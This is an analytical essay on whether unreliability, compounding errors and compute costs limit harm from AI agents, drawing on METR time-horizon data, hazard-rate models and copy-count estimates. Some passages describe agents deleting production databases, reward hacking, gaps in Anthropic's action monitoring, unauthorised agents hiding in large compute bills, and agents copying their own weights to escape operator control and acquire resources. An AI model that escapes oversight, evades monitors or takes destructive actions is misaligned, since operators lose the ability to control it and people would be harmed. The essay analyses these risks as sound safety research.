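In a company, other people have to review most work before it counts as finished. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

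A developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI and kept climbing with practice, but it approached double only in the tenth month. The exact effect of AI is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The gains were also concentrated in newer code, and the company was unusually keen on AI, so gains elsewhere would probably be smaller.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not undo more changes than before, so there is no sign yet that quality fell. But code review is one point where a colleague can notice a problem and refuse, and the company's measure of success did not show that this check was weakening.

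*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap on a much larger scale. It compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before and after they took up AI tools. The cumulative increase in commits, or saved changes to code, was 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But developers with AI tools started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases than those without, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

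Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to people who cannot work any faster at the later stages of production. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another: at zero, extra AI is useless without extra human effort, and higher values mean that AI can replace people more easily. A standard production function with this elasticity and, for illustration, equal weights on the two inputs is:

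*Output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The AI and human inputs both start at 1, so output does too. If the AI input rises to 2.8, representing 180% more coding, and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI input would raise it by at most 26%. The equal weights are a guess, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases. The result also means a faster model would add very little unless people changed how they test, approve and release software.

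### Which work is fast

Agents are faster than people when they can check their work easily and reliably. The Bun port is the clearest case. Kirgis and colleagues list others, including experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model, and a program could measure every attempt. On such tasks an agent can fail on most attempts and still outperform people, because each failure uses few resources and the check catches it.

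Speed helps much less when a person has to judge the result, as in research or in deciding which software is worth releasing. Penetration testing falls in between because a tester can often confirm that a weakness is real, but no program can certify that every important weakness has been found. ARTEMIS sometimes made mistakes even in confirming weaknesses.

These limits restrain harm much less than they restrain useful work. People slow agents down mostly because someone has to accept what the agents produce. But an agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones without anyone accepting the result, and an accident doesn't have to meet any standard of quality. For mistakes of this kind, how fast an agent acts is a better guide to the danger than its record as a researcher. The success of some deliberate misuse is also easy to check. An intruder who tries thousands of ways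 into a system usually finds out quickly which of them worked, and the failed attempts matter little.

So the sceptics' point that agents are unreliable is weakest for simple accidents and for harm that an agent can attempt repeatedly with quick feedback. It is much stronger for harm that depends on long-term judgment. Leeson, for example, could not test beforehand whether his next explanation would be believed, and one bad answer could have ended the scheme.

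## Task length and compounding errors in METR's measurements

The sceptics' second objection is that errors compound over a long task, which should make agents bad at carrying out long harmful plans. Whether that is reassuring depends on how fast their success rate falls as tasks get longer, and on whether an agent that usually fails can still do harm.

Most of the evidence about task length comes from METR, the organisation that counted the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

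### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed rating an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is updated as METR tests new models, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents can also run for much longer than their time horizons, as in the six-day research trials and the 11-day Bun port, but a long run doesn't guarantee an acceptable result.

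METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, and a program can score the result. To time a task, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. These professionals are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

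The agent attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without really doing the task, and corrects the scores where necessary. It then fits a curve to the results. Written in terms of task length, the curve is:

*Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter.

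When the curve becomes less steep, the 50% horizon can grow much faster than the 80% horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies a *b* of about 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a *b* of about 0.6. The 50% horizon had grown almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon had not even doubled.

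### From minutes to the limit of the test

METR (2026) re-estimated its older results in January with a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The first five values below come from that update. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The confidence intervals show how much the estimates could vary by chance.

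| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
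| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are probably a little high. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours by April.

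The doubling time depends on the start date used. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The slowest rate gives 3.6-fold growth in a year, and the fastest about 17-fold. The choice of tasks accounts for some of this variation. When METR enlarged the task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed.

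Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He reports that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the growth in those two years may look more impressive than it was. The easy stretch does not explain the later growth, since the horizon still had a doubling time of under four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when models were well beyond it.

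METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable, because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. METR needs some tasks that an agent cannot do to find the limit of its ability, and it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR about the result for Opus 4.6. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the scoring is in dispute and METR does not regard the figures as robust.

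In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

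### Why errors should compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any wrong step ruins the whole. If the steps are independent:

*Chance of completing the task = p^n*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts. With 95% accuracy per step, it succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 150.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, applied this reasoning to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of making a correct answer impossible, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that errors are inherent in this way of producing text.

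The mathematics is right, but it omits repairs. If the agent that errs on 1% of steps fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps cause the task to fail, and it completes the 100 steps 90% of the time. In the Bun port, for example, the compiler reported most early errors and an agent then fixed them. So *p* has to mean the chance that a step leaves no unrepaired error, which depends on the task and its tests as well as on the model.

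### Ord's half-life and Hamilton's correction

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared the compounding argument with METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given that none has happened yet. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. Success then falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

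*S(t) = 2^(−t/h)*

*S(t)* is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and the 50% horizon *h* is the half-life. This is the same p^n formula, where each step is an equal stretch of human working time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon gets through each hour's worth of work 94.4% of the time and completes a 48-hour task (four half-lives) 6% of the time.

Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, or ten minutes for the agent in the example.

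Ord noticed that people did not fit this pattern. The human professionals in METR's data completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

Agents do not quite fit it either. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a Weibull distribution, which adds a second number, *k*, to the model:

*S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)*

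This is Ord's original formula when *k* is 1. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a *k* significantly below 1 for every model he examined. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis and accepted Hamilton's result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

The values for AI models cluster around 0.6 and have barely changed as the models improved. Newer models have a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but it declines in much the same way. The human value is about 0.37. With a *k* of 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40% of the rate after one hour, compared with 23% for the human value. The table applies each value to an agent or person with a 12-hour horizon.

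| Human time for the task | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than Ord's first model predicts. Sceptics can find some support in both results. An agent you would trust with a ten-minute job fails it five times as often as the half-life suggests, but its chance of completing a three-week job is small rather than negligible. People with the same time horizon would do even better on long tasks.

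METR's data compare success on short tasks with success on long ones and do not track when a given attempt went wrong. A falling hazard rate in these data therefore doesn't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they work, for example because those that survive the first hours have understood the problem. Ord had already pointed to another possible explanation in 2025, which is that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a half-life of 48 hours for some agent and the other half a half-life of 3 hours. The agent would complete 45% of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 48-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard rate fitted to the first figure would predict 4% for the second. The average success rate falls slowly because the agent still completes many of the easier tasks, even though the hazard rate is constant within each task.

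In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore depends partly on which tasks an agent can do at all.

Horizon estimates are very uncertain at high reliability. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, the Weibull model with a *k* of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of 37 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that its 99% horizons are 20 times as long, which would be about 12 minutes here. There isn't enough data to tell which model is right, and Ord stresses that nobody knows, though he slightly favours the Weibull.

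### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The p^n formula suits this test unusually well because the number of steps is known. In one set of ten attempts an agent completed the attack three times, and in another set six times. If all steps were equally hard and independent, three completions in ten would imply a success rate of 96.3% per step, since 0.963^32 is 0.3. Six in ten would imply 98.4%.

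Because errors compound, developers can double the number of complete attacks by cutting the agent's errors from 3.7% to 1.6% of steps. This sensitivity also makes long plans look impossible shortly before they become feasible. For example, with a 90% success rate per step, the agent would finish the range about once in 30 attempts.

But ten attempts is a very small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the two results might reflect luck as much as skill. The steps are also surely not equally hard. If one of them defeats the agent in most attempts and the rest are easy, the average success rate per step is a poor predictor of results on a different network.

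An incomplete attack may also do damage. With a 96.3% chance of success at each step, an agent would reach the halfway point in 55% of its attempts, nearly twice as often as it would finish. By that point in a real intrusion, it might already have copied passwords or broken something.

### Reliability in ordinary work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected when METR's figure for Mythos Preview caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that reliability has always been the main problem with this kind of AI. Mythos still has plenty of room for improvement on METR's tasks if the required success rate is 80% or 95%. The tasks are also limited to software, and success on them does not mean that Mythos can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours.

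METR does publish 80% horizons, but it stops there because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Marcus is still right that the headline number is no guide to dependable performance. Hamilton's analysis strengthens Marcus's case on short tasks, where reliability is worse than the simple half-life model implied.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people is small and biased. Kwa and colleagues had listed several ways their tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

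Companies have begun to publish figures from real work, which avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on its own researchers' use of agents, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

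These figures fit a falling hazard rate better than a constant one. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, agents that completed 46% of the shorter tasks in October would complete 21% of the longer ones at a constant rate, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. They completed 35%. In March they completed 13% of the longer tasks, compared with the 5% expected at a constant rate. The two groups may contain different kinds of work, so this is only a rough check, but it uses data from outside METR's test.

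The October figures imply a 50% horizon of between two and three hours, far below METR's 16 hours for a model tested months earlier. The technology writer Ramez Naam emphasizes this gap. He calculates that OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable on research tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for its own staff when it released Gemini 4 Argon, with an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these figures with estimates for current models that extend METR's trend using a general index of AI capability. Those estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Google's chart covers a single period, so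 it provides no growth rate to compare.

Part of the gap comes from the people used for comparison. METR times outsiders who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. A job that takes a Google insider nine minutes might take a METR contractor an hour and a half. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. Another part comes from comparing horizons at different success rates. An agent with a 50% horizon of two and a half hours and a *k* of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 23 minutes, so 16 minutes at OpenAI is less surprising than it seems beside the headline figure of 16 hours.

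Naam's conclusion about usefulness holds after these corrections. An agent given a real research task of a few hours should still be expected to fail more often than not. The evidence on the trend is harder to interpret, because success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months in the same OpenAI data.

### Unreliable agents and harm

Unreliable agents can still cause harm. Naam and Marcus are mainly concerned with useful work and with forecasts of superintelligence, where failure means that little gets done. But a failed attempt at a useful task can itself cause damage, as when coding agents have deleted production databases. A low success rate increases the danger of such accidents.

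Suppose a company gives agents 10,000 short tasks a day, the agents fail one in five, and one failure in a thousand destroys something valuable. The company would average two such accidents a day. If a better model halves the failure rate and the company responds by giving the agents four times as many tasks, it would average four. These numbers are invented, but people tend to delegate more to agents that work better.

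We can learn almost nothing about such accidents from a time horizon. Few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, so an agent that damaged something unrelated on the way to a correct answer could still get full marks. We also can't tell from a failed run whether the agent simply gave up or did something destructive. We would need separate counts of harmful actions, like the count of unrequested file deletions in the APEX-Agents trial.

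Deliberate harm differs from useful work in another way, because an attacker may need only one success. With *m* independent tries at a chance *p* each:

*Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^m*

If 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, each have a 1% chance of success and their attempts are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all follow the same line of thought and so succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 1%. Between these extremes, the chance depends on how many really different attempts the 700 agents make.

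| Independent attempts among 700 agents | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 70 | 51% |
| 700 | 99.9% |

Attempts by copies of one model are probably far from independent. GPT-5's results are evidence of this, since it always solved some tasks and never solved others. If it had a 50% chance on each try at the remaining third of tasks, six tries would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 66%, compared with 98% if tries were independent. But an attacker can make attempts more varied by giving agents different instructions, targets or models. Agents that share what they learn may also do better on later tries.

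The shape of the success curve matters even more for long plans. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 240 hours, or six working weeks, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon attempts it. Under Ord's original model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, the agent's chance of success is about one in a million, rising to only 0.07% over 700 independent tries. Under the model that replaced it, with a *k* of 0.6, the chance is 1.5% on one try, and at least one success in 700 independent tries is almost certain. Compounding errors would then offer little protection against long plans that an agent can attempt many times.

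That calculation extrapolates the curve far beyond the longest tasks METR has tested. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which is least plausible for the hardest tasks. Some plans may be impossible for every copy of a given model, however many times it tries. Still, the half-life formula does not prove that long attacks are out of reach.

Compounding errors remain an obstacle when an agent has only one chance. Even on the more favourable curve, an agent that has to complete a 48-hour plan at the first attempt fails about 80% of the time, and a fraudster whose first failed lie brings in the auditors can't make hundreds more attempts. How many tries agents get depends on whether early failures alert someone who can stop them, and on how much each try costs.

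## How many copies the compute budget allows

Every attempt costs money because a running copy of a model occupies computer chips. The sceptics' third objection is that this cost limits the number of agents. A well-known counterargument is that anyone who can afford to train a powerful model can also afford to run an enormous number of copies.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made that argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagined a model that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can do remotely from a computer, and assumed it would arrive around 2036. Training such a model would take far more computing power than running one copy, so its developers could run many copies on the same chips once training ended.

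Karnofsky adapted his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and that one copy would need 10^14 FLOP for each second it ran:

*10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time*

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number running at once depends on how long training took, and could be over 900 million if the chips did all the training in four months. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, so he treated the figure as a starting point.

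Karnofsky's estimate that running one copy takes 10^14 (100 trillion) FLOP a second still looks reasonable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100–600 billion FLOP per token. A copy writing 50 tokens a second would therefore need 5–30 trillion FLOP a second. Epoch AI also estimates that chips deliver only 5–30% of their theoretical capacity when they run models, so the copy would need hardware with a theoretical capacity of between 17 and 600 trillion FLOP a second, a range that includes Karnofsky's figure.

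The size of the training run matters more, because the number of copies rises in proportion to it. A US executive order used 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for models that might be dangerous. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, a training run of that size uses enough compute to run about 32,000 copies for a year. He gets 300 million copies by assuming a training run 10,000 times as large.

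Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a smaller and nearer-term version of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a powerful future model whose training resources could run "millions of instances" of it, a number he says matches the projected size of chip clusters by about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10–100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world might limit its speed.

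However, developers may have other uses for the chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls the idea of training a digital researcher on a cluster and then running millions of copies on it "irregular". Most computing power at cloud companies would serve customers, whose payments have to fund training and experiments. A company that gave its whole cluster to its own agents would lose that income.

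### Models that think for longer

Toby Ord gives another reason to expect fewer copies in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Since late 2024, developers have improved models partly by letting them reason at length before they answer, which uses more inference compute. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute for each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

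His rules of thumb show how much it matters whether a developer improves a model with more training or more inference. He suggests that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, so a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times as much training. Developers usually use 25 times as much training compute by making the model five times as large and training it on five times as much data, and the larger model needs about five times as much compute to run. The table starts with a developer who can run one million copies, and assumes that training always takes the same time, so a bigger training run needs a bigger cluster.

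| Improvement | Size of cluster | Compute per copy | Copies at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 25 times the training compute | 25 | 5 | 5,000,000 |
| 100 times the inference compute | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Both improved models are equally capable, but the developer can run 500 times as many copies of the one with more training.

Long reasoning can lower either the speed of each copy or the number of tasks under way. A copy that thinks for longer before each step takes fewer actions per hour, which this report counts as lower speed, but it uses the chips at the same rate, so the budget allows just as many copies. If the system instead makes many attempts in parallel and picks the best, each task takes up many copies, so fewer tasks are under way at once. Total actions per hour fall in both cases.

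Ord also expects users to spend unevenly. Someone might pay for 1,000 times the normal amount of reasoning on a difficult mathematical problem and none extra on an easy one. An agent that deletes files or tries passwords may need very little reasoning per action, so the compute needed for deep reasoning is a poor guide to how many such agents a budget allows.

Developers can recover some of the lost copies by using inference compute during training. They have a model think for a long time about many problems, then train a new model to reach the same answers quickly. Ord's argument applies to any extra thinking the finished model still does in use. He later argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that this kind of scaling accounts for most of the recent progress.

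### Counts and estimates

The best public count of agents at work in one company comes from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as "over 30,000". The count excludes Anthropic's other internal platforms and all of its customers. It also covers only the agents Anthropic chose to run, which may be far fewer than it could run.

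Estimates of capacity are far larger and much less certain. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, starts from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. If each token were worth one token of human thought, and people think at 380 words a minute, OpenAI could have matched the daily output of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, while a person thinks the equivalent of about 30,000 tokens in that time. Adjusting for this difference reduces the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people, which gives Ord's argument some support.

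Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is so wide that the estimate is only a rough guide to scale. A "digital worker" here is an amount of output, counting only tasks that the model can do. If every copy wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, 19 trillion tokens a day would mean about 4.4 million copies running at once. Most of them would have been busy answering ChatGPT users and unavailable for other work.

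The supply of AI chips has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million during 2025. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million AI chips worldwide in August 2026, doubling roughly every nine months.

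Chip counts may understate the growth in agents. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity for 30,000 agents this year would grow to nearly 140,000 next year.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running cheaper ones. Li and Bye base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Delays in building data centres could postpone when those numbers are reached.

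| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Copies of a hypothetical human-level model, for one year | About 300 million |
| Epoch AI | Digital workers OpenAI could deploy in 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| Anthropic, via Mint | Agents actually at work on one internal platform in August 2026 | About 30,000 |
| Li and Bye | Agents that two years of new chips could support worldwide | Tens to hundreds of millions |

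Karnofsky's number is therefore plausible within a few years for all the world's new chips combined, though he was writing about one developer. The agents would be today's models rather than the human-level workers he imagined, and would belong to many companies with different aims. Neither difference does much to reduce the risk of accidents. Thirty thousand agents in one company is already about 25 times the number in the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

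More copies do not always get proportionally more work done. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes a July 2026 finding that even millions of virtual researchers might not bring runaway progress soon, because only so much research can happen in parallel. Harm that needs a long sequence of steps may face the same limit, but separate accidents do not, since each agent can have one independently of the others.

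### What an agent costs

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. At an illustrative price of $20 per million output tokens, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second costs $3.60 an hour, and 1,000 such agents cost about $86,000 a day. Epoch AI used a price of $10 for GPT-5 in October 2025, which would halve both costs.

These sums leave out the cost of reading. At each step, an agent normally rereads its task history, including files and earlier results. If the history is 100,000 tokens long and the agent takes 45 steps an hour, it reads 4.5 million tokens an hour. At an assumed $2 per million, with no discount for text it has already read, this adds $9 an hour, two and a half times the cost of its writing.

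The trials described earlier suggest that the fuller figure is realistic. The Bun port cost about $165,000 over 11 days and ran at most about 64 copies at a time, so each copy cost at least about $10 an hour. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent in the research trial spent $3,000 in a little over two days, or about $60 an hour. At $10 an hour, near the low end of this range, 1,000 agents would cost $240,000 a day. Anthropic's 30,000 would cost $2.6 billion a year at that price, although Anthropic doesn't pay retail prices to run its own models.

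These costs are an obstacle to repeated attempts at a long plan. The previous section described 700 tries at a project that would take a person six weeks. If each try took an agent 48 hours at $10 an hour, the series would cost $336,000. A government or a successful criminal group could pay that, but few individuals could.

How long the obstacle lasts depends on prices. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 each year. If the price of these agents fell at that rate, a year later the 700 tries would cost about $26,000.

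Cheaper tokens do not necessarily make a completed task cheaper, since newer agents may use more of them:

*Cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ chance of success*

Suppose the price per token falls 13-fold but a newer agent uses 26 times as many tokens per attempt, so each attempt costs twice as much. If the chance of success rises from 20% to 60%, the cost per completed task still falls by a third. If it rises only to 30%, the cost per completed task increases by a third.

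The price of a fixed level of ability can therefore fall steeply while people who want the best results spend more on each task. Ord noted that OpenAI had already begun charging ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference compute. Someone trying to cause harm needs to pay only for the weakest agent that can do the job, and its price is more likely to fall.

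Agents already cost much less than people for work they do well. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1–10, compared with $50–100 in pay. Companies therefore already have a strong reason to run large numbers of these narrow agents. The first AI systems to match people across most kinds of work may still cost more than human labour, as Ord suggested, which would slow their spread.

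### Agents on their operator's account

An agent that a company deploys runs on the company's account, so the budget limits how many copies run and for how long. Whoever monitors the spending may notice if the number of copies jumps.

The budget is a strict limit only if spending stops automatically when the money runs out. If 1,000 agents each cost $10 an hour, an automatic cap of $10,000 would stop them after one hour. If the company only checked the bill on Monday morning, the agents could run for 60 hours over the weekend and spend $600,000. Knight Capital's $2 million limit had the same weakness because it could not block any orders.

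Even a strict cap on compute spending may be much larger than the amount needed to run agents that cause a serious accident. The 50 agents in the first section's invented example did $50,000 of damage, but at $10 an hour they would have cost only $1,000 to run. Cutting the budget to seven copies, to match the clerk, would have meant giving up the useful work of the other 43, and a company that wants that work will pay for all 50.

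Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, Mint reported. If these all came from the 30,000 agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, and at $10 an hour each decision cost about 22 cents. Each agent's rate was less than half the 100 actions an hour in the invented example, and some busy people could match it. But no office could match the agents' combined rate of more than 370 decisions a second.

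People cannot read that much, so Anthropic relies on other software. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week, or one for every 4.5 million decisions.

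This is much closer supervision than the clerk in the example had, and checking each action before it happens can prevent harm that even a quick halt would be too late to stop. But these are Anthropic's own figures, and we can't tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones got through. The monitor may also miss the same problems that the agents miss.

The compute bill is also less useful as a warning when a company runs many agents. Thirty unauthorised agents would quadruple the bill of a company that normally runs ten, but they would add 0.1% to Anthropic's, which someone looking only at the total would be unlikely to notice.

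### Agents without an account

A thief who stole a model's weights, or an agent that copied its own weights and left its operator's control, would still have to pay for the computing power to run each copy. The Forethought essay predicts that this cost will matter more as models use more inference compute. Stolen weights would then be worth less, and models whose weights anyone can download would be less dangerous to release, because most people could not afford to run them at scale.

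Running one agent continuously at $10 an hour costs about $88,000 a year. The $104,000 median loss in the employee fraud data would pay for one agent for about 14 months, or 1,000 agents for just over ten hours. A single theft of that size could keep a small group running, but a large group would need a steady income.

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects a population of human-level AI systems to earn money for computing power, win human allies and obtain servers that nobody could easily shut down. He describes this part as speculative, and it assumes much more capable systems than today's. An agent working for itself would also compete with companies that rent out similar agents, and competition should push the price of such work down towards the cost of running them. The agent could then cover its own running costs but would have little left over to fund more copies. Stolen money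 or computing power would remove that constraint, so security may limit unauthorised agents more than the price of tokens does.

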